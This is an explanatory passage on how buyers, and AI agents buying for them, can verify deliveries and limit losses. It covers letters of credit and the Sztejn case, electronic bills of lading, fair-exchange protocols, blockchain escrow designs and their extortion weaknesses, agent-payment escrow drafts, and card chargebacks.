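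Most banks follow rules published by the International Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation. The current version, *Uniform Customs and Practice for Documentary Credits* (2007), is known as UCP 600 and is unrelated to the Universal Commerce Protocol. Under Article 5, "Banks deal with documents and not with goods, services or performance". The bank examines only the documents, within five banking days, and must pay if they appear on their face to comply. It accepts no liability if a document is false or the goods do not exist.

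This is very close to what the user's software does with a receipt, and some of the detailed rules are useful to anyone writing a contract for an agent. If a credit contains a condition but doesn't name a document that would prove it, the bank disregards the condition. A buyer who writes "the kettles must be of good quality" but asks for no inspection certificate therefore has no protection on quality. Under AP2, the shop refuses an order with a limit it doesn't recognise. This serves the buyer better, because she finds out before paying that nobody will enforce her condition.

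If the credit requires a certificate from an "independent" or "qualified" inspector without naming one, the bank will accept a certificate from anyone except the seller, even a relative of the seller. As with receipts, the buyer should name acceptable signers in advance.

UCP 600 also lets a bank accept a transport document with the words "said by shipper to contain", which mean that the carrier is repeating the seller's description and hasn't checked the contents. A courier's receipt has to appear to carry the courier's name, its stamp or signature, and the date it picked up the goods. This requirement doesn't cover what was in the package or whether it arrived. A carrier's signed statement about the kettle could sensibly include "said by shipper to contain", so that no program treats a copied product name as something the carrier observed.

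### Fifty cases of cowhair

The best-known test of these rules began in January 1941, when Chester Sztejn and a partner agreed to buy bristles from Transea Traders, a company in Lucknow. The Schroder bank in New York issued a letter of credit. Transea loaded fifty cases onto a steamship, got a bill of lading from the steamship company and prepared the invoices. The documents all described the goods as bristles, but according to Sztejn, the cases contained cowhair and rubbish. Transea's documents went through the Chartered Bank, which asked Schroder for payment on Transea's behalf. Sztejn sued to stop the payment.

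The Chartered Bank asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the documents matched the credit and that nothing else concerned a bank. Justice Shientag of the New York Supreme Court refused in *Sztejn v J Henry Schroder Banking Corporation* (1941). He agreed that banks should generally pay on the documents alone, and thought it would be "most unfortunate" if they could look beyond them whenever a buyer complained about quality, because sellers rely on prompt payment. But he held that this rule shouldn't protect a seller who had deliberately shipped worthless material, if the bank learned of the fraud before it paid.

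The decision is narrower than its fame suggests. The Chartered Bank asked for the lawsuit to be dismissed before trial, so the judge had to treat Sztejn's account as true, and the ruling doesn't establish what was in the crates. Schroder didn't want to pay until a court had decided who was right. If it had already paid after reasonable checks, the law would have protected it, and Sztejn would have had to pursue a company in Lucknow. And if the Chartered Bank had been a *holder in due course*, roughly a party that had bought the right to payment in good faith, it could have collected despite the fraud.

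A digital signature wouldn't have changed the outcome for Sztejn, because the bill of lading was genuine and the steamship company really had taken fifty cases on board. Somebody had to open a case to find out what was inside. So when agents make purchases, a verifier should routinely accept a valid set of documents but have a way to stop payment if credible evidence of fraud arrives in time. A program that pays automatically as soon as the signatures verify can't do this unless its designer builds in a way to stop.

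### What electronic bills of lading fix

Other trade frauds involve documents that are themselves false. In 2024, a Singapore court convicted Lim Oon Kuin, the founder of the oil trader Hin Leong, of cheating the bank HSBC. HSBC had paid out about $112 million based on forged paperwork for two oil sales that never took place. Digital signatures are a good defence against this kind of fraud. A forger who invents a sale to another company doesn't have that company's private key, so a bank that requires the company's signature, and gets its public key independently, should notice that there is no valid signature.

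UCP 600 allows electronic signatures on documents, but a bill of lading needs more than a signature because possession of it matters. Anyone can copy a signed file, and the signature verifies on every copy. If a seller could show the same valid bill to two banks, each might lend against the same cargo. Electronic bills therefore rely on a system, often a shared register, that records who controls the document. UK law has treated electronic bills like paper ones since September 2023, provided that a reliable system distinguishes the bill from copies, protects it from unauthorised changes and lets only one person control it at a time.

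An electronic bill can thus establish who issued the document, that nobody has altered it, and who is entitled to the goods now. It also travels faster than paper, which can arrive after the ship. But the shipping company still hasn't looked in the crates, so an electronic bill would have given Sztejn perfect title to his fifty cases without revealing that they held cowhair. The company can also issue a second bill for the same cargo through a different system, by mistake or for a bribe, and neither register will show a conflict unless the two exchange information.

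### When the record is the result

Some tasks don't involve physical goods. Suppose the user tells her agent to send €55 to a friend instead of buying a kettle. Money in a bank account is a debt that the bank owes the account holder, and that debt exists in the bank's ledger. When the friend's bank adds €55 to his account, he has the money. A signed statement from that bank is therefore about as direct as evidence can get, because the bank largely creates the fact by recording it. The user has to assume that a carrier has the authority to confirm a delivery, whereas the bank's authority to confirm this payment comes mostly from how banking works.

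It matters which bank signs, because the user's bank can confirm that €55 left her account, but only the friend's bank can confirm that it reached his. The word "largely" is needed because banks correct mistaken entries and a court can order a bank to return money. The record also doesn't prove that the money went to the right person, as the two successful attacks on TraceGrant showed.

A domain name is similar. If the agent registers a web address for the user's business, the result is an entry in a database run by a *registry*, the organisation in charge of an ending such as .com. The internet's name servers follow that database, so the entry is what makes the name work. The agent usually buys through a *registrar*, a retailer of domain names, which may report success before the registry has the entry. The user's software can look up the name in the registry's public records without asking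 the agent or the registrar. Those records may hide the owner's identity, so the software should also check that the user can control the name, for example by changing a setting and seeing whether it takes effect. It also has to check the spelling, since a registry will accept a misspelt name.

When the purchase is a file, the verifier can examine it directly. If a software publisher lists the hash of a program, the user's software can download the program, compute its hash and compare the two. This catches an empty, wrong or corrupted file in a fraction of a second. Automatic checks work less well for something made to order. If the agent commissions a translation, the user's software can confirm that a file arrived and that it is in French, but someone who reads French still has to judge its quality.

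Many purchases involve both a record and a later delivery. An airline creates a reservation by entering it in its booking system, so a signed confirmation from the airline is excellent evidence that the reservation exists. It doesn't prove that Friday's flight will take place, just as a signed order doesn't prove that the goods will arrive.

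## Holding the payment until delivery is confirmed

Even if nobody can prove that the right kettle reached the user, she can limit her loss from a failed delivery, most obviously by withholding the €55 until she has the kettle. This moves the risk to the shop, which has to send a kettle to a stranger who may never pay. Researchers call this problem *fair exchange*, and they have known since 1980 that two parties who distrust each other can't fully solve it on their own.

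### Why somebody has to go first

Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in *Fair Exchange*, consider two parties who each have an electronic item and a description of the item they want in return. A protocol for swapping the items has to meet three requirements:

- *Effectiveness:* if both parties follow the protocol, neither wants to back out and both items match their descriptions, each party gets the other's item.
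- *Termination:* a party that follows the protocol eventually reaches a definite end, either success or abort.
- *Fairness:* if one party cheats, or an item doesn't match its description, no honest party gains or loses anything valuable.

Even and Yacobi proved in 1980 that no protocol can guarantee all this if the two parties exchange messages only with each other. Suppose the user is buying a file with digital money, using a protocol that is supposed to make the sale fair. The protocol has to end, so one message must give her the last piece of information she needs to use the file. The seller doesn't trust her, so it will send that message only if it already has the money. A dishonest seller could then keep the money and never send the message, so the protocol isn't fair. If the seller sends the file before it has the money, the user can stop without paying.

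Pagnia and Gärtner published another impossibility proof in 1999, which relates fair exchange to the problem of getting computers to agree when some of them may fail. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) assumed a network in which messages arrive within a known time, so that the parties can use deadlines, and still found no solution without someone whom every party trusts in advance.

Even, Goldreich and Lempel (1985) point out in *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* that the 1980 proof covers protocols in which one message makes the whole item available and earlier messages reveal nothing about it. Their protocol avoids this by releasing signatures gradually. Each side creates pairs of secrets, and both secrets from any one pair together count as its signature. Each side uses a technique called oblivious transfer to send the other one secret from each pair, without learning which one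 the other received. The two sides then take turns revealing all their secrets, one bit at a time.

To cheat, a party has to falsify at least one secret in every pair and hope that the other side doesn't already know it. With 20 pairs, the chance of getting away with this is about one in a million. If one side stops early, the other is at most one bit behind and needs about twice as much computing to work out the rest. This is nearly fair if both have similar computers, but it doesn't work for physical goods such as a kettle, which can't be sent one bit at a time.

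### Calling the third party only after a dispute

The simplest fair exchange uses a trustee. Both parties send the trustee their items, and it checks them and passes them on. The trustee then has to take part in every sale, including the great majority in which nobody cheats. An *optimistic* protocol involves the trustee only if something goes wrong. For a file, Pagnia and colleagues describe a version that works roughly like this:

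1. The seller encrypts the file with a random key, and encrypts that key so that only the trustee can read it.
2. The seller sends the user both, together with a signed statement that contains descriptions of the file and the payment, the hash of the encrypted file, and the encrypted key.
3. The user checks the hash and the signature, and pays.
4. The seller sends her the key, and she decrypts the file.
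5. If the seller doesn't send the key, she takes the signed statement to the trustee. Once the trustee is satisfied about the payment, it decrypts the key and gives it to her.

A dishonest seller could encrypt rubbish in step 1. The trustee would then recover only rubbish, but the signed statement would show who was responsible. To prevent this, the trustee can inspect the file before any sale, encrypt it and sign the result, which takes more of its time.

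*A fair protocol for signing contracts* reduces the third party's work even further. Its judge isn't involved when both parties are honest, and can settle a dispute with a simple calculation, without keeping records of earlier cases. However, Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues proved in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that in any fair, timely and optimistic protocol, a party that holds off calling the third party gives its opponent an advantage. Broadly, the opponent alone can decide for a time whether the deal goes ahead, so a seller in that position could wait to see whether somebody offers more.

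### Paying for a file by revealing its key

With some digital goods, a blockchain can replace the human trustee. Goldfeder, Bonneau and colleagues, in *Escrow protocols for cryptocurrencies*, cite a method called zero-knowledge contingent payment, which Gregory Maxwell proposed in 2011. The sale goes as follows:

1. The seller encrypts the file with a key *k*, and gives the user the encrypted file and the hash of *k*.
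2. The seller proves, without revealing *k*, that the key with this hash decrypts the file to the promised content.
3. The user locks her payment in a transaction that pays the seller only if the seller publishes a value with that hash. If the seller doesn't do so by a deadline, she gets the money back.
4. The seller publishes *k* to collect the money, and the user reads *k* from the blockchain and decrypts the file.

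In a public demonstration in 2016, a buyer paid in bitcoins for the solution to a Sudoku puzzle. Both sides trust the blockchain to enforce the condition in step 3, so this is consistent with Even and Yacobi's result. The method works only for content that a program can check, such as a puzzle solution or a file with a known hash.

Steps 2 and 4 don't work for a kettle. In step 4, publishing the key both collects the payment and delivers the file, so neither can happen without the other, but publishing a key can't deliver a kettle. Step 2 fails because the shop can't lock a kettle in a way that lets the user's software confirm its model and condition before she pays.

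Mistakes are also more expensive with physical goods. A user who falsely claims that a file never arrived gains nothing when the trustee sends a second copy, but a user who falsely claims that the kettle never arrived gets a second kettle or €55. A third party that settles disputes over kettles therefore has to work out who is telling the truth.

### Escrow with two of three keys

In *escrow*, a third party or a program holds the payment until the parties meet an agreed condition. In the simplest form, the user sends the money to a mediator, who passes it to the shop after the kettle arrives. Silk Road, an illegal online marketplace that used Bitcoin, worked roughly like this. The mediator has to handle every sale and can steal the money, and the user can't reverse a bitcoin transfer.

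The user can't solve this by leaving a signed bitcoin payment with the mediator. She can spend the same coins elsewhere until the payment is on the blockchain, and once it is there, the shop has the money.

Goldfeder and colleagues describe a better arrangement that was already in use. The user pays into an address for which she, the shop and the mediator each hold a key, and any two of the three can move the money. If the kettle arrives, she and the shop sign a payment to the shop. If they agree that it got lost, they sign a refund. The mediator signs only if they disagree, together with the side it believes.

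The user should keep this key out of the agent's reach, as with her signature for the delivery. If she receives the kettle but ignores the request to sign, the shop has to ask the mediator for its money, so she can delay the payment but can't keep the money.

The mediator can't take the money on its own, but it can conspire with one side against the other. Goldfeder and colleagues explain that no design can prevent this, because a mediator that can give the money to the rightful party over the other's objection can also give it to the wrong one.

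The mediator could also refuse to decide, or demand a bribe for deciding. One remedy is to make the mediator put up a bond as large as the payment. The mediator can recover the bond only with a secret number, which the user and the shop reveal when one of them collects the money. In a dispute, they withhold the number until the mediator has signed a decision. This gives the mediator a reason to decide, though not necessarily correctly. It also requires the mediator to put up money for every sale.

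Alternatively, the parties can appoint several mediators. The user might choose two, the shop another two, and both together a fifth. The money moves if the user and the shop both sign, or if one of them signs with three of the five mediators. If the other four mediators always support the side that chose them, the jointly chosen mediator decides. That person needs to be trustworthy, but no single mediator can block a decision by refusing to act.

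Any number of mediators would have to judge the same imperfect evidence about the parcel. Goldfeder and colleagues state that a seller of physical goods can't prove cryptographically that it behaved honestly. They expect mediators to rely on tracking numbers and delivery signatures, which have the weaknesses described in the previous section.

Escrow also costs money. Goharshady (2021), in *Irrationality, Extortion, or Trusted Third-parties*, lists high fees among his objections to third parties, and notes that Amazon charged sellers between 6% and 25% of the price. On a €55 kettle, that is €3.30 to €13.75, though Amazon does much more for a seller than hold the payment. If a mediator charges 6% and always returns the money when a delivery fails, its fee is worth paying, on average, only if more than 6% of the shop's orders would otherwise end in a total loss. The fee is probably worth paying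 at an unfamiliar shop, but not at a well-known one.

### Deposits that both sides can lose

Some programmers have tried to do without the mediator. In 2014, a project called BitHalo introduced an escrow in which both the buyer and the seller lose money if they disagree. Goharshady analyses a version that runs as a program on a blockchain.

Suppose a kettle costs €60, the most that the user allows. She pays in €120, which is the price plus a €60 deposit, and the shop pays in a €60 deposit. After the delivery date, each tells the program whether the kettle arrived. If both say yes, the shop gets €120 and the user gets €60 back. If both say no, each gets a full refund. If they disagree, the program destroys all €180. The table shows what each of them gains or loses in money, leaving out the kettle itself:

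| | Shop says "delivered" | Shop says "not delivered" |
|---|---|---|
| User says "delivered" | User −€60, shop +€60 | User −€120, shop −€60 |
| User says "not delivered" | User −€120, shop −€60 | User €0, shop €0 |

If each side expects the other to tell the truth, both do best by telling the truth themselves. Suppose the kettle has arrived and the user expects the shop to say so. Confirming costs her €60 and denying costs her €120, so she confirms. If the kettle hasn't arrived and she expects the shop to admit it, telling the truth costs her nothing and lying costs her €120. A shop that expects the user to be truthful also gains from telling the truth. It ends up €120 better off than if it lied when the kettle has arrived, and €60 better off when it hasn't.

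But the program can't check whether the kettle arrived, so the table is the same either way. If the kettle never left the warehouse, both sides saying "delivered" is as stable as both telling the truth. A dishonest shop can exploit this by sending nothing and declaring "delivered" as soon as the program accepts declarations. The blockchain is public, so the user sees the false declaration before she makes her own. Telling the truth would then cost her €120, while agreeing with the lie would cost her €60. If she cares only about her own money, she agrees, and the shop gains €60.

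The user can do the same to an honest shop. She takes the kettle and declares "not delivered" first. The shop can agree and get its deposit back, or contradict her and lose another €60. Whichever side records its declaration on the blockchain first has the advantage.

Changing the user's deposit doesn't remove the problem. If she deposits *D* euros on top of the price, falsely denying a delivery costs her *D* more than honestly confirming it. But contradicting a lying shop also costs her *D* more than giving in, which lets the shop extort her. With no deposit, she could contradict a lying shop at no extra cost, but she would have no financial reason to confirm a real delivery.

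Keeping the declarations secret doesn't prevent extortion. Each side could first submit a hash of its answer mixed with a random value, and reveal the answer only after both hashes are in. This works for sealed bids in an auction because bidders want to hide their bids. But a shop that wants to extort money wants the user to know its answer. It can send her the answer and the random value before she answers, and she can check them against the hash.

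The program could punish either side for sharing its secret early by letting the other side submit that secret and take all the money. The shop then needs a way to convince the user of its answer without revealing the random value. In Goharshady's solution, the shop locks ten times the price, here €600, in a second program that returns the money only if the shop's hidden answer was "delivered". The user can see that any other answer would cost the shop €600.

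Goharshady generalizes this trick. If both parties care only about their own money, and the blockchain can run arbitrary programs, a seller can extort the buyer under any escrow that involves only the two of them. The seller uses two additional programs, one that returns a deposit only if the seller sticks to "delivered", and another that pays the buyer if the seller acts differently in the real escrow. In the kettle example, where nobody can gain or lose more than €120 in the escrow, Goharshady's formulas imply that the shop would have to lock €241 in the first program and €483 in the second. It would get both sums back after a successful extortion.

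The proof depends on the user always giving in to save €60. Real people often refuse out of anger, which makes extortion less profitable. Suppose a kettle costs the shop €40, so an honest sale earns it €20. Extortion earns €60 if the user gives in and loses €60 if she doesn't, so it is more profitable than an honest sale only if more than two-thirds of users give in. A larger deposit from the shop would raise that threshold, but it would also give a dishonest user more power over the shop.

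Two honest parties can also disagree. If the driver leaves the parcel at the wrong flat, the carrier records it as delivered, but the user has no kettle. She and the shop both report what they believe, and the program takes €120 from her and €60 from the shop. If a user is on holiday and declares nothing, the program usually treats that as confirmation, whether or not the parcel arrived. Given how often deliveries go wrong, a mediator seems a much better choice for a kettle. Goharshady notes that escrows with a third party were more common on Ethereum, a major blockchain for such programs, presumably because a human can settle disputes.

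### Who decides in escrows built for agents

Recent designs for purchases by agents also rely on a third party, often a piece of software. In *VCAP-AP2 Binding*, Stone (2026) proposes a way to connect AP2 to an escrow system called VCAP (Verified Commerce for Agent Protocols). Stone works for SwarmSync.AI, which his examples name as the verifier's platform. The IETF hosts the draft, which he submitted in March 2026 and which expires in September.

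The draft is based on version 0.1 of AP2. According to Stone, a payment in that version can carry the release condition "delivery-confirmation", but AP2 doesn't define what counts as confirmation or who provides it. Version 0.2 uses mandates and receipts that have no field for delivery, so the draft would probably need substantial changes to work with it.

Stone counts a delivery as confirmed when a verifier returns "passed" within the dispute window, seven days in his example, and supplies a valid hash and authentication code for its evidence. The verifier may be a program that controls a web browser, a language model or a person. The seller gets the money if the result is "passed", and the buyer gets a refund if it is "failed". If there is no result in time, the payment stays reserved and the case goes to manual review, but Stone doesn't specify in the draft who does it.

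In his worked example, the verifier opens a web page for a $50 job and looks for the words "Project completed". This is weak evidence if the seller controls the page, because the seller can write those words without doing the work. If the buyer had ordered a kettle, the verifier could use a browser to check the carrier's tracking page, but not the contents of the box.

The authentication code is an HMAC, and the marketplace and the verifier share its secret key. The marketplace could therefore forge a confirmation, and the user, who doesn't have the key, can't check one. Stone writes that anyone with the evidence can recompute its hash, but doing so shows only that the evidence matches the hash, not who produced it.

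The draft's rules for rejection are also too broad. A delivery counts as rejected if the authentication code is invalid, so someone who corrupts the verifier's message could turn a successful delivery into a refund. An invalid message should leave the delivery's status undecided, under Toraman's rule that missing evidence doesn't prove that nothing happened.

For sellers in its highest trust category, the draft lets the marketplace hold only half the payment, accept the seller's word that it delivered, and shorten the dispute window to 24 hours. In the kettle example, €27.50 would never enter escrow, and the seller could release the rest by claiming that it had delivered. A good record is a reason to trust a seller, but a seller could build one on cheap orders before cheating on an expensive one.

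An escrow program on a blockchain can instead name an *evaluator* when the buyer creates the job. The program pays the seller if the evaluator's key signs an approval, and refunds the buyer if it signs a rejection. The program treats the evaluator's decision as final, so the choice of evaluator matters more than the code. If the user is the evaluator, she can keep the kettle and still sign a rejection. If the seller is the evaluator, it can approve its own work, and if the agent is the evaluator, the payment again depends on the agent's report. The evaluator therefore has to be someone independent who, unlike the mediator in the three-key arrangement, is involved even when nobody disagrees.

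For goods that only an inspection can verify, Goharshady mentions using a third party who receives the parcel for the buyer and reports only whether it contained the right item. This would settle most disputes about an item like a kettle, but paying someone to open the parcel might easily cost more than the risk justifies.

TessPay's program releases the money after a group of validators accepts the session proofs and other evidence described earlier. Goenka and colleagues argue that AP2 relies on the shop's honesty because it doesn't verify the work before the shop collects the money. Their criticism is fair, but TessPay would also pay for a missing kettle if the carrier's tracking page wrongly showed it as delivered.

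### Reversing a card payment

Most users already have a simpler protection. If the user pays by card and the kettle doesn't arrive, she can complain to the card issuer, which can reverse the payment through a *chargeback*. Goldfeder and colleagues count reversible payments as a kind of escrow, because a third party can still take the money back after the shop has received it.

This fits Pagnia and colleagues' rule for optimistic protocols that the party whose item a third party can revoke should send it first. The user can pay on Tuesday because the issuer may be able to undo the payment later. The shop can't safely send the kettle first because nobody can undo the delivery. Pagnia and colleagues add that the parties must not be able to revoke their own items. If the user could reverse the payment herself, she could wait for the kettle and then take back the €55.

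In a chargeback, the card issuer decides first. It hears the buyer's complaint, and the shop can contest the claim with evidence. If the dispute continues, the card network's procedures may settle it. For a missing parcel, the shop's evidence is usually a tracking record, the delivery address and any signature the carrier collected, which is much the same material an escrow mediator would see. Like escrow, a chargeback can be decided wrongly if the carrier's record is inaccurate or the buyer is lying.

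Escrow and card payments differ mainly in who has the money in the meantime. In escrow, the shop waits for its €55 until the user confirms delivery or the mediator decides. With a card, the shop normally gets paid much sooner, but weeks later it may lose the money as well as the kettle. Small shops may prefer early payment despite that risk. A user who pays by card has to notice any problem and complain in time. Pagnia and colleagues describe many payments as revocable only for a limited period, such as a few weeks. If an agent makes the purchases, the user may not remember what should have arrived, so her software should store the promised delivery date and the complaint deadline, and ask her on Friday evening whether she has the kettle.

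When an agent makes a purchase, a separate question is whether the user authorised it. A signed mandate helps answer that question, but it doesn't help settle a complaint that nothing arrived. Neither AP2 nor Verifiable Intent determines who wins such a dispute, so a claim for a missing kettle presumably goes through the same process as if the user had bought it herself.

The agent's choice of payment method can remove this protection. A direct transfer of digital currency has no issuer that can reverse it, so the user would need to arrange an escrow before the agent pays. The user's mandate should limit how the agent may pay as well as how much. For a €55 kettle from an unfamiliar shop, a card is probably the best choice, since it requires no new software and the shop is likely to accept it.
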